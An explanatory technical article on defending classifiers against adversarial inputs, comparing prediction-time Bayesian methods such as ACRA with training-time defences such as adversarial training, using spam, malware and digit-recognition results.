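# Moving a classifier's reasoning about adversaries from prediction time into training

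## What does it mean for a classifier to reason about an adversary?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate email. Developers usually build one by fitting a statistical model to correctly labelled examples, and they rely on future inputs resembling those examples. That reliance is unsafe when somebody gains from a wrong answer and can tamper with the input. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such settings. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) divide attacks by what the attacker can reach. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data, while evasion attacks alter only the inputs that the finished model receives. One defence against evasion is to estimate what each input looked like before any tampering and use that estimate to classify it.

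Spam filtering is the oldest worked example. A simple filter called naive Bayes learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then adds up the evidence from the words in a new message. A spammer can keep the sales pitch intact and append words typical of legitimate mail until the filter accepts the message. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A second filter, which allowed for the added words, missed 93.

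### The unaware rule and the aware rule

Let x be the originating input (the message as its sender first wrote it), x' the message that arrives, which may have been altered, and y the true label. For a simple filter, x and x' are each a row of ones and zeros recording which words are present. Training on clean data yields p(y | x), the probability of label y given a clean input x.

An unaware classifier receives x', treats it as clean, and picks the label with the highest p(y | x'). An aware classifier treats x as unknown and averages over the possibilities. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach*, give the rule: choose the label y that maximises

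Σ_x p(y | x) p(x | x')

where p(x | x') is the probability that x was the original, given that x' arrived. (For continuous inputs an integral replaces the sum.) Nobody can observe p(x | x') directly, but Bayes' rule supplies it:

p(x | x') = p(x' | x) p(x) / Σ_z p(x' | z) p(z)

The sum in the denominator runs over every possible original z. The term p(x) is the distribution of clean inputs, which the designer can estimate from untampered training data. The term p(x' | x) is the attack model, a probability distribution over what an adversary would turn x into, including the chance that the adversary leaves x unchanged.

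Suppose a message arrives containing the words "prize" and "seminar", and there are only two possibilities. Either the original contained only "prize" and someone added "seminar", or nobody changed the message. The following calculation uses invented figures.

| Possible original | p(x) | p(x' \| x) | Product | p(x \| x') | p(spam \| x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" only | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 2/3 | 0.9 |
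| "prize" and "seminar" | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1/3 | 0.2 |

The unaware rule uses the bottom row's spam probability of 0.2 and delivers the message. The aware rule computes 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.2, or about 0.67, and blocks it.

The average rests on an assumption that Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, state openly: the label depends on the original input alone, so that for anyone who knew x, the altered x' would add nothing. This holds for an attacker who alters inputs regardless of their label. It does not quite hold for spam, because spammers alter only spam, and an added word is then itself evidence of guilt. If every altered message in the example was spam, then spam accounts for 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.022 of all mail arriving in this form and legitimate mail for 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The spam probability is 0.73, not 0.67. Naveiro,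 Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, build the asymmetry into their rule. When both kinds of error are equally bad, their filter blocks x' if

p(spam) Σ_x p(x' | x, spam) p(x | spam) > p(legitimate) p(x' | legitimate)

If the spammer can add at most one word, the sum covers the received message and every version of it with one word deleted. The number of messages in the sum grows very quickly as the list of possible changes gets longer, which is the main obstacle to using the rule.

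In practice, the two errors are rarely equally bad. In the experiment above, Dalvi and colleagues scored a correct decision at 1, a missed spam at −1 and a blocked legitimate message at −10. Under those payoffs, a filter should block a message only when it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. The ratio in the example is 0.022 to 0.008, or 2.75, so even the aware filter would let that message through.

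A malware experiment by Gallego and colleagues suggests that averaging over the possible originals of an altered program helps little without a decent model of the attacker. Their classifier sorted programs into three kinds of malware and a harmless class using 76 yes-or-no features, with 68% accuracy on clean data. Accuracy fell to 52% when an attacker could change one feature. It stayed at 52% when the classifier averaged over all originals one change away, treating each as equally probable, but rose to 66% when the averaging used a model of what the attacker wanted. The test favoured the defender, because the researchers centred the defender's beliefs on the simulated attacker's true values.

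### Where an attack model comes from

Dalvi and colleagues modeled classification as a game between two players with stated payoffs. The filter gains from correct decisions, while the spammer gains from each delivered spam and loses something for each change made to a message. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Computing one is generally infeasible because the number of available strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features, so they studied a single round. The filter trains on unaltered mail, the spammer finds the set of changes that gets a message through with the smallest loss, and the filter then computes which original messages that spammer would have turned into the one received.

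This approach requires each side to know the other's payoffs, and the spammer must also know the filter's learned probabilities. The filter can then predict the spammer's best move, so its attack model assigns each possible move a probability of zero or one. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that such knowledge was "unlikely to be the case in practice", and their result of 93 misses came from a test in which the spammer behaved exactly as the filter assumed.

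Adversarial risk analysis is a Bayesian method in which the defender predicts the opponent's action by solving the opponent's decision problem, while allowing for uncertainty about the opponent's aims and beliefs. Naveiro and colleagues applied it to spam by putting probability distributions on the spammer's gain from a delivered message, the cost of adding a word, the spammer's willingness to take risks, and the spammer's estimate of the chance of detection. The computer draws a set of values, finds the spammer's best attack under them, and repeats. If the best attack is to add "seminar" in 300 of 1,000 draws, the attack model gives that change a probability of 0.3.

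The spammer's estimate of the chance of detection is hard to model because it depends on how the filter works, which depends on what the filter's designer believes about the spammer, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop at the level where no more information is available and use a vague probability distribution there.

Rios Insua and colleagues report results from a test on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a spammer who could add one word. The plain filter's accuracy fell from 88.6% on clean mail to 76.1% on attacked mail, while the aware filter reached 91.9% on attacked mail. The aware filter did better under attack than the plain filter did on clean mail because this spammer hardly ever sends spam unaltered, so a legitimate message that happens to resemble unaltered spam is no longer suspect. The gain therefore depends on the spammer behaving roughly as predicted.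 Naveiro and colleagues checked this by moving the spammer's estimate of detection away from the value the filter assumed, and accuracy stayed above 87% in every setting they tried.

### Planning for the worst case instead

Most work on deep neural networks avoids the question of what an attacker is likely to do. It fixes a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make by some stated measure, and asks for the most damaging change within it. For images the usual budget lets every pixel move by at most a small amount ε. For spam it can be a maximum number of altered words per message, as in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this view its standard form: find the model parameters θ that achieve

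min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of changes δ that the budget allows, L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label, and E is the average over clean inputs and their labels. (Mądry and colleagues use the phrase "attack model" for the set S, which carries no probabilities.)

The two views can lead to different conclusions about the same message. Suppose spammers add "seminar" to only one "prize" message in a thousand. The aware rule then puts the probability of spam at about 0.20 and delivers the message, because messages with both words are much more often legitimate than spam. In a worst-case analysis, the filter fails whenever a spammer gets a message delivered by adding one permitted word to a message it would have blocked, however rarely this happens.

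The worst-case view ignores the attacker's motives, which is useful when nothing is known about them. If the worst-case loss is small, no permitted change fools the model, whoever is attacking. But this approach spends effort on changes that nobody makes and guarantees nothing about changes outside the budget. The probabilistic view can use real knowledge of attackers, but it inherits every error in the attack model. Arce and colleagues show that their probabilistic version reduces to adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs attacked during training, when all the probability is on a single attack and the model's parameters are a single estimate.

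Finding the most damaging change exactly is intractable for large networks, so researchers approximate it with gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input records, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value increases the loss, and how fast. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses only the directions:

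x' = x + ε sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. This would be the strongest possible attack within the budget if the loss were linear in the input, and it is the strongest for logistic regression, a simple two-class model. Such small changes do so much harm because they add up. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the model's internal score shifts by εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white. Deep networks are less linear but still vulnerable. Gallego and colleagues report that FGSM cut a digit classifier's accuracy from 99% to 62%.

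Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated smaller steps, each of the form

x_{t+1} = Π[ x_t + α sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) ]

where α is the step size and Π brings the result back inside the budget, for images by clipping any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, it can follow a curved loss that FGSM would misjudge. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. It is a conjecture supported by experiment, and they allowed that isolated, worse points could exist. Both attacks also require the model's gradients, so they describe an attacker with inside knowledge or a defender testing its own system.

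### When the work is done

Reasoning about an adversary can happen at three stages. Before training, people decide what attackers want, what they know and what they can change, and express these assumptions as an attack model or a budget. During training, simulated attacks can shape the model's parameters. At prediction time, the system can do extra computation on each input, as the aware rule requires. Arce and colleagues call training-time defences proactive and prediction-time defences reactive. *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the 2020 paper, presents one of each, with the training-time defence meant for large problems.

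Reasoning about adversaries during training is attractive because it amortises the computation, which is done once and then serves many later predictions. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) illustrates the idea with the language model BLOOM, which took over a million hours of computing to train but could then produce text on a single graphics processor, using far less energy than boiling water for a cup of tea. Amortisation also applies to optimisation. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes methods that learn to predict the solutions to similar, recurring problems instead of solving each one afresh. If training takes extra time T and each later prediction saves time s, the two balance after T/s predictions. For example, a hundred extra hours of training that save a tenth of a second per prediction are recovered after 3.6 million predictions.

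Researchers use the word "amortised" loosely. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) proposes a strict test, under which a method is amortised only if it gives its approximate answer directly, without further training or an additional approximation procedure, for any input from the distribution it was built for. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) likewise claims rapid answers only for new data from the same or a closely related source. This limit on the inputs matters more in security than elsewhere because an attacker can change tactics after the classifier is trained.

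## Why is the full calculation too slow at prediction time?

The aware rule sums over every input an attacker might have started from, using weights from an attack model. Naveiro and colleagues turned the rule into a working spam filter called ACRA, short for adversarial classification based on adversarial risk analysis. ACRA does nearly all of its reasoning about the spammer after a message arrives and repeats that work for every message.

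### How ACRA classifies one message

Before any mail arrives, ACRA trains a naive Bayes filter on untampered messages. This gives the share of mail that is spam, p(spam), and the probability of each pattern of words among spam and among legitimate mail. When a message x' arrives, ACRA goes through four steps.

1. It lists every original x that a permitted attack could have turned into x', including x' itself.
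2. For each x on the list, it simulates the spammer's decision K times, with newly drawn aims and beliefs each time. Each simulation scores every attack available from x and records the best one.
3. It takes the share of the K simulations in which the best attack produced x' as its estimate of p(x' | x, spam).
4. It multiplies each estimate by p(x | spam), adds up the products, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold t.

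The threshold collects everything that does not depend on the spammer:

t = c p(x' | legitimate) p(legitimate) / p(spam)

Here c reflects how bad the two kinds of error are, and it equals 1 when they are equally bad.

In the spam test, the central values were a gain of 5 for a delivered message, a loss of 5 for a blocked one, a cost of 0.5 for an added word, and a risk parameter ρ of 0.5. The simulated spammer's utility is exp(ρ × (gain − cost)), so the spammer is risk-seeking. Suppose, using invented figures, that the spammer expects the filter to catch a message 90% of the time unaltered and 60% of the time with "seminar" added. Sending it unaltered has an expected utility of 0.1 × e^2.5 + 0.9 × e^−2.5, or about 1.3. Adding the word gives 0.4 × e^2.25 + 0.6 × e^−2.75, or about 3.8, so the spammer adds it. The next simulation draws slightly different values, and the spammer may choose a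 different word.

### The cost of one prediction

The steps are nested, so their costs multiply. If |X'| is the number of originals on the list and G is the cost of simulating one decision, then classifying one message costs

K × |X'| × G

The number of simulations, K, has to be fairly large because the attack probabilities are estimates from random draws. If the true probability is p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). For p = 0.3, this is about 0.014 with 1,000 simulations and 0.046 with 100. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many simulations.

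Naveiro and colleagues remark that G could depend on the number of attacks available to the spammer. In their published routine it does, because every simulation scores every available attack. Consider a message that contains 10 of the 54 words in the filter's dictionary. If the spammer can add at most one word, there are 11 possible originals. If the original is the received message itself, the spammer has 45 choices (add one of the 44 absent words, or do nothing). For each of the other ten originals, the spammer has 46. Simulating each original once therefore means scoring 505 attacks, and doing so 1,000 times means scoring 505,000. If the spammer can add two words, there are 56 possible originals with roughly 1,000 choices each, and the total rises to about 60 million. Allowing the second word makes the list of originals about 5 times as long and the number of attacks scored in each simulation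 about 23 times as large.

Before the simulations start, the classifier must also calculate how suspicious each altered message would look to a filter that allows for added words, because the spammer's estimated chance of detection centres on that value. This takes another sum over possible originals for every attack that the simulations will score.

A filter can find the spammer's best attack without scoring every possible one. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) describes how Dalvi and colleagues did this. Each possible change to a message lowers both its spam score and the spammer's payoff, and the spammer wants the set of changes that brings the score below the blocking line with the smallest loss of payoff. This is an integer programme, an optimisation problem with all-or-nothing choices, and finding an exact solution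 can be slow when there are many possible changes. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the filter knows the spammer's payoffs, so they had to solve the problem only once for each original message. A filter that is uncertain about the payoffs has to solve it K times for each original, with different payoff values each time.

### How the list of originals grows

Suppose an attacker can switch any of 54 yes-or-no features on or off. If the attacker makes at most two changes, there are 1 + 54 + (54 × 53)/2 = 1,486 possible originals. The times below assume a computer that simulates a million decisions a second, which is generous given what each decision involves.

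| Features changed | Possible originals | Simulated decisions (K = 1,000) | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 55 | 55,000 | 0.06 seconds |
| At most 2 | 1,486 | about 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| At most 3 | 26,290 | about 26 million | 26 seconds |
| Any number | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1.8 × 10^19 | about 570,000 years |

ACRA's main spam test was easier than the first row. Its spammer could only add words, so a message had one more possible original than it had dictionary words, up to 55 for a message containing all 54. The method is practical there because the researchers assumed a very limited attacker. With n features and at most k changes, the list of possible originals grows roughly as n^k, and with no limit on the changes it grows as 2^n.

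The list of possible originals is far longer for images. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (2020) uses the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whose images have 28 × 28 pixels with 256 grey levels each. There are 256^784 such images, or about 10^1888, and without a limit on the attacker any of them could be the original. The paper suggests limiting the attacker to changes within some distance, which makes the list much shorter but still far too long to go through. If each pixel can move by at most one grey level, which nobody would notice, most pixels have three possible original values and the list has up to 3^784 entries, about 10^374. If the attacker can change only one pixel, but to any value, there are 199,921 possible originals. Going through a list of that length is conceivable, but letting the attacker change a second pixel raises the number to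 about 20 billion.

The same growth occurs outside adversarial risk analysis. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, model the problem as a game in which the defender does not know the attacker's objective. In their game, the number of possible inputs is exponential in the number of features, and the number of possible classifiers is exponential in the number of inputs. They avoid searching either set by proving that the equilibrium classifiers are threshold rules with few parameters, which can be fit during training.

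### Sampling originals instead of listing them

ACRA also needs p(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class, but most neural classifiers learn only p(y | x). Gallego and colleagues therefore developed a second method that works with both kinds of classifier. If this method can sample N likely originals from p(x | x'), it runs the classifier on each and averages the outputs to approximate the aware rule.

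The computer draws the sample with approximate Bayesian computation, which uses repeated simulation in place of a probability that is hard to calculate. It draws a clean input x from a model of clean data, then draws a label for it from p(y | x). If the label is malicious, the computer simulates the attacker's best change to x; if the label is harmless, it leaves x unchanged. It keeps x only if the result matches the x' that actually arrived, and it repeats the process until it has kept N inputs.

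The example of the message containing "prize" and "seminar" shows why this works. Out of every 100 simulated messages, 4 contain only "prize", and the attacker adds "seminar" to 2 of these. One more message contains both words from the start. So 3 of the 100 match the received message, and 2 of those 3 began as "prize" only, which is the 2/3 that Bayes' rule gave. In general, the computer proposes each x with probability p(x) and keeps it with probability p(x' | x), so the originals it keeps appear in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives.

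In the example, only 3 proposals in 100 survive, so each kept original takes about 33 attempts on average. The acceptance rate is the probability that a fresh simulation reproduces x' exactly, and it falls sharply as the number of features grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each feature of a simulated input matches the received one with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An input with 76 features would then match in full about once in 3,000 attempts, and one with 784 pixels about once in 10^36.

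Two approximations raise the acceptance rate. The first is a tolerance, so the computer keeps x if the simulated input is close enough to x'. The second is to compare summary statistics, a few numbers that stand in for the whole input. In the same illustration, comparing only 12 of the 76 features and allowing one mismatch raises the acceptance rate from 1 in 3,000 to about 2 in 3.

With both approximations, the kept inputs are likely originals of anything that resembles x' on the chosen features, rather than of x' itself. The remaining 64 features go unchecked. A looser tolerance makes the sample depend even less on x'. If the tolerance is so loose that every proposal passes, the sample is a random draw of clean inputs, and the classifier outputs the overall frequency of each class for every message.

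The malware experiment by Gallego and colleagues used this sampler. With a tolerance of 1, accuracy on attacked programs was 66%, close to the 68% on clean data. Naveiro Flores (2020) describes the set-up in *Contribuciones a la Seguridad del Aprendizaje Automático*. Half of the programs were harmless and half were trojans, adware or viruses. The 76 features recorded whether particular instructions, system calls and header entries were present. The base classifier was multinomial regression, a simple linear model for several classes. For the comparison, the researchers used the 12 features with the largest coefficients.

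At a tolerance of 2, five sampled originals per program were enough to beat the undefended classifier, and accuracy levelled off quickly as the number of samples grew. Lowering the tolerance improved accuracy but increased the running time, so Naveiro Flores settled on 1, which gave reasonable results in moderate time.

The sampler would need more computation with a larger model than these figures suggest. An attacker who can change one feature of a program chooses among 77 versions, including the unaltered one. In this experiment, the attacker estimated the classifier's response to each version by averaging over 40 nearby programs. Simulating one attack this way takes 77 × 40 = 3,080 evaluations of the classifier, and the computer may discard the result. Each evaluation takes a handful of additions with multinomial regression, but a deep network requires a forward pass, which is a full run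 from input to output.

*Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* applies the same sampler to spam, with 11 summary features, a tolerance of 1 and 20 sampled originals per message. This recovered most of the accuracy that four classifiers had lost to the attack. According to the paper, however, the sampler can converge very slowly when the set of originals is huge, and the method needs a model that can produce realistic clean inputs, which is itself demanding for images.

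### How far the work can be cut

Naveiro and colleagues proposed several ways to make ACRA faster while leaving the work at prediction time. The most obvious is to sample from the list of originals instead of going through all of it. Drawing messages at random from p(x | spam) would be wasteful, because hardly any of them could have become x'. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing only from the list, in proportion to p(x | spam), and correcting the total afterwards:

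total ≈ (Q / N) × Σ p(x' | x_n, spam)

Here x_1 to x_N are the sampled originals, and Q is the sum of p(x | spam) over the whole list. The number of simulated decisions falls from K × |X'| to K × N.

This stops the simulations, which are the slow part, from depending on the length of the list. But Q is still a sum over every original, so Naveiro and colleagues are only partly right to say that the dependence is removed. Naive Bayes treats words as independent within each class, which allows a shortcut where a program builds up the sum one word at a time. More realistic models of the inputs generally don't allow this. In Naveiro and colleagues' tests, N was also a fixed share of the list, so the work still grew in proportion to the list's length.

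The second way to save time is to stop early. After each sampled original, ACRA updates its estimate of the total and the uncertainty of that estimate. If the estimate exceeds the threshold by at least two standard deviations, the filter blocks the message without processing more originals. ACRA doesn't stop early for legitimate mail, which always uses the whole sample.

Naveiro and colleagues tested both savings together on the 4,601 emails. The spammer could add one word, and they ran 1,000 simulations per original. The speed-ups are relative to the full calculation.

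| Share of originals sampled | Accuracy | Share of spam missed | Median speed-up | Mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (full ACRA) | 0.919 | 0.177 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.912 | 0.174 | 1.31 | 4.86 |
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.199 | 2.00 | 5.30 |
| 25% | 0.885 | 0.260 | 3.69 | 6.20 |
| 10% | 0.841 | 0.370 | not reported | not reported |

Sampling half the originals lowers accuracy only slightly, and sampling a tenth still gives higher accuracy than the undefended filter's 0.761. As the sample shrinks, nearly all the extra errors are missed spam. This is consistent with the stopping rule, which requires a clear margin before the filter blocks anything.

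The median and the mean differ so much because a few messages trigger the stopping rule almost at once. The mean is less useful for planning because averaging speed-ups exaggerates the total time saved. Suppose the system classifies nine messages twice as fast and a tenth 35 times as fast. The mean speed-up is 5.3, but the ten messages take about 45% of the original time, so the system handles mail only 2.2 times as fast.

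The third saving comes from parallel computing. The terms of the sum do not depend on one another, so different processors can calculate them simultaneously and can also divide up the K simulations within each term. On a 16-core processor, with half the originals and no early stopping, the median speed-up was 4.5 and the mean 4.9. This shortens the wait for an answer, but the total computation stays the same and the extra processors cost money.

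When it sampled half the originals, the method also worked against a spammer who could add two words. Naveiro and colleagues tested it on three email collections, and it performed much better than the undefended filter on all of them.

| Collection | Undefended accuracy | ACRA accuracy, half the originals |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Spambase | 0.724 | 0.904 |
| Enron-Spam | 0.534 | 0.824 |
| Ling-Spam | 0.800 | 0.958 |

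On Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam, the undefended filter missed every spam message. Based on these results, Naveiro and colleagues call ACRA largely feasible. That is fair for spam filters with a few dozen features and an attacker who makes one or two changes.

A designer can also reduce K, at the risk that a possible attack never comes up in the simulations and gets a probability of zero. Naveiro and colleagues suggest adding one to the count of every attack, so that the estimate becomes

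(times the attack came up + 1) / (K + number of available attacks)

This works when the available attacks are few compared with K. With 100 simulations and 1,000 available attacks, an attack that came up 50 times gets a probability of 51/1,100, or under 5%, instead of 50%. The correction then outweighs the simulation results, so K cannot be reduced much when the attacker has many options.

The last proposal is a regression metamodel, a statistical model that approximates a slower calculation. The designer runs the full simulation in advance for selected pairs of x and x', then fits a regression that predicts p(x' | x, spam) from the pair. At prediction time, the filter gets each attack probability from the regression instead of a simulation. For 54 features and at most two changes, 1,486 evaluations of the regression would replace about 1.5 million simulated decisions.

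Unlike the other savings, this one does part of the work before any message arrives, and every later prediction reuses that work. Naveiro and colleagues did not include it in their published tests, so its accuracy is unknown. The regression would have to be reliable for pairs outside its training data, and the designer would need to refit it whenever the filter changed, because the spammer's choices depend on what the filter catches. It also does not shorten the list of originals.

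### Why images remain out of reach

Most of these savings only divide the work by a modest number. Sampling half of 10^374 originals leaves 5 × 10^373, which is still far too many for sixteen processors. Importance sampling can use a fixed N, such as 1,000, however long the list is, but almost every sampled original would contribute nothing. An attacker who looks for the most damaging change to a particular image will produce one altered image, or a few, out of an astronomical number. For nearly every x on the list, the chance that this is exactly the x' that arrived is practically zero. The sampler would have to draw originals that lead to x', but finding those originals is the problem that sampling was supposed to solve.

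A tolerance does not help much either. Attacks on images typically change each pixel very slightly. If the tolerance is larger than the attack, the computer keeps nearly the same originals whether or not it simulated an attack, so the attack model barely affects the result. If the tolerance is smaller, the acceptance rate is again close to zero. Summary statistics would have to be few but still sensitive to tiny changes spread over hundreds of pixels, and no obvious set is both.

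Arce and colleagues tried a different shortcut on MNIST. They let the training images stand in for the set of all possible originals, and weighted each training image x_i by the probability that an attacker would turn it into x':

p(y | x') ≈ Σ_i w_i p(y | x_i), where w_i = p(x' | x_i) / Σ_k p(x' | x_k)

Their version also averages over many sampled settings of the network's parameters, so the sum has a term for every pairing of a training image with a setting. The entire training set has to stay available while the network is in use. The weights in the sum are also hard to compute for attacks that search step by step, such as projected gradient descent, because a program can run the attack but there is no formula for the probability of a given result. Arce and colleagues got around this in their experiments by adding random noise to the attack, which gives the result a known distribution.

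Under a strong gradient attack, the better of their two versions classified 81% of digits correctly, against 6% for the undefended network. On clean images, however, accuracy fell from 96% to 89%, which they put down to excessive smoothing of the predictions. The experiment suggests that a crude version of the full calculation can offer real protection on small images. They offered it as a conceptual check and cited the high computing cost as their reason for concentrating on training-time defences. (Purification makes a more drastic cut, replacing the average over originals with a single restored input.)

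The same researchers have reached similar conclusions about scale over several years. Gallego Alcalá judged that reasoning about the adversary at prediction time could take too much computation for applications that need fast answers from large deep models. In the 2024 version of their paper, Gallego and colleagues present the sampler as only an initial procedure. Arce and colleagues write that approximate Bayesian computation scales poorly with the size of the input. They see more promise in neural posterior estimation, in which a network learns from simulated examples to estimate a distribution such as p(x | x'), but they did not try it. Like the regression metamodel, it would move much of the simulation from prediction into training.

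## How can training do the reasoning in advance?

During training, the original input x is known, so a program can simulate an attack on it using only the attack model p(x' | x). At prediction time, the classifier receives only x', the input after any attack, and has to compute p(x | x'), which also requires a model of clean inputs and a sum over every possible original.

Like the prediction-time sampler, a training program can simulate attacks on clean inputs. The sampler had to discard every result that did not match the message it had received, but the training program can keep them all. Each result is an attacked input with a known label, so a classifier can learn from it as it would from any other labeled example.

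### Learning the aware rule from attacked examples

The invented figures for "prize" and "seminar" show what such a classifier learns. Out of 10,000 clean messages, 400 contain only "prize", and 360 of those are spam. Another 100 contain both words, and 20 of those are spam. Suppose a simulated attacker adds "seminar" to half of the 400 messages that contain only "prize", whatever their label. The training set now has 300 messages with both words, and 200 of them are spam, 180 from the altered messages and 20 from those that had both words from the start. A filter fitted to this set therefore learns a spam probability of 2/3 for messages with both words. The aware rule gave the same answer by averaging over the original messages.

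The match is no accident. If a program draws a labelled clean example and attacks it, the resulting pair (x', y) follows the distribution

p(x', y) = Σ_x p(x, y) p(x' | x)

A sufficiently flexible classifier that minimises the usual log loss on many such pairs converges to p(y | x'), which is what the aware rule computes. Averaging over the training examples performs the sum over originals. This doesn't require a model of p(x), because the training set is already a sample of clean inputs. The simulated attacker can also use the label. If it altered 200 spam messages and no legitimate ones, the filter would train on 220 spam and 80 legitimate messages with both words and learn a spam probability of 0.73, the same as the label-dependent rule gave earlier.

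This argument assumes that the attack model is correct and stays fixed, but real attackers respond to the classifier. Once a filter stops treating "seminar" as evidence that an email is legitimate, spammers will add some other word, and the attacked training examples containing "seminar" will be out of date. Most training-time defences therefore generate new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training.

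### Adversarial training

Adversarial training does the reasoning in advance for the worst case. In the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, the inner maximisation searches for the most damaging permitted change to each training input, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the resulting loss. Training alternates between the two.

1. Take a batch of clean inputs with their labels.
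2. For each input, start from a random point within the perturbation budget and run several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current network.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked inputs, keeping the original labels.
4. Change the parameters θ slightly in the direction that reduces this loss, then take the next batch.

Step 4 treats the attacked inputs as ordinary data, although they depend on θ. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the search has found a unique maximum. Under those conditions, the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not fully meet them, since many have kinks in their loss and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the shortcut still works in practice. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack levelled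 off after a few PGD steps and was much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

Replacing PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) saves time because FGSM solves the inner problem as though the loss were linear, but the network then learns to resist a weaker attack.

The trained network classifies x' in a single forward pass. Mądry and colleagues' best network for handwritten digits was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 46%. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. The network's parameters now have to encode what a prediction-time defence would compute for each input.

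Adversarial training does not learn the aware rule, because it ignores how often attacks happen. If the budget allows the attacker to add "seminar" to any of the same 10,000 messages, the solution to the min-max problem gives messages with only "prize" and messages with both words the same spam probability. If the two probabilities differed, the attacker could add the word to the spam or to the legitimate messages, whichever did more harm. The shared probability is 0.76, because 380 of the 500 messages in these two groups are spam. The filter therefore ignores "seminar", which is sensible if spammers add it constantly but discards useful evidence if they rarely do.

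### Training against an uncertain attacker

Gallego and colleagues wanted a training-time method that could handle large problems and still account for uncertainty as adversarial risk analysis does. Their method requires a classifier whose output probabilities are differentiable in its parameters β, as in logistic regression and neural networks. It uses a random attack instead of the single worst one, and several sets of parameters instead of one.

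For continuous inputs such as images, Gallego Alcalá gives the simulated attack as a series of noisy gradient steps:

x_{t+1} = x_t − ε sign(∇_x log p(y | x_t, β)) + N(0, 2ε)

The last term is random noise with variance 2ε. Without it, the update would be PGD with no projection step, since lowering the log-probability of the true label is the same as raising the loss. The defender does not know how strong the attack will be, so the program draws the number of steps from a Poisson distribution and the step size ε from a beta distribution rescaled to exclude extreme values. It can also choose at random between kinds of attack.

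With ε = 0.01 and pixel values between 0 and 1, each step moves a pixel by 0.01 in the damaging direction and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The damaging moves add up across pixels, while the noise partly cancels. In a linear model with 784 weights, all of size m, the damaging moves in one step shift the score by about 7.8m, and the noise typically shifts it by about 4m.

There is no simple formula for the probability that this attack produces a particular result, but training does not need one because it only has to run the attack.

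The attacker, for its part, is unlikely to know the defender's exact network. To represent this, the method trains with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to each parameter update:

β_{t+1} = β_t + η ∇_β [log p(y | x, β) + log p(β)] + N(0, 2ηI)

Here η is the learning rate, p(β) is a prior distribution over parameters, and x is a clean or an attacked input, in equal proportions. With noise of this size, the parameters do not settle at one best value. They wander among plausible values, and over a long run they visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the training data. The program keeps K of the settings it visits and uses them to classify a new input by averaging:

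p(y | x') ≈ (1/K) Σ_k p(y | x', β_k)

The rule takes x' as it arrives and makes no attempt to recover the original.

Training on the equal mix of clean and attacked inputs assumes that the attacker alters half of all inputs. If attacks are rarer than that, the classifier will overestimate the chance that an input that looks altered really was.

Gallego Alcalá argues that the noisy updates sample from the posterior given the combined clean and attacked data. The argument treats the data as fixed, but the attacked inputs depend on the current parameters and change with every update. Arce and colleagues prove that a similar problem undermines Bayesian Adversarial Learning, a 2018 method by Ye and Zhu that alternates between sampling parameters and sampling attacked data. The learner samples parameters with probability proportional to exp(−L) times a prior, where L is the loss, while the adversary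 samples data with probability proportional to exp(+L) times a penalty for large changes. No joint distribution can have both of these as its conditional distributions, because the loss enters them with opposite signs. The alternation may still produce a robust classifier, but it does not sample from a valid posterior.

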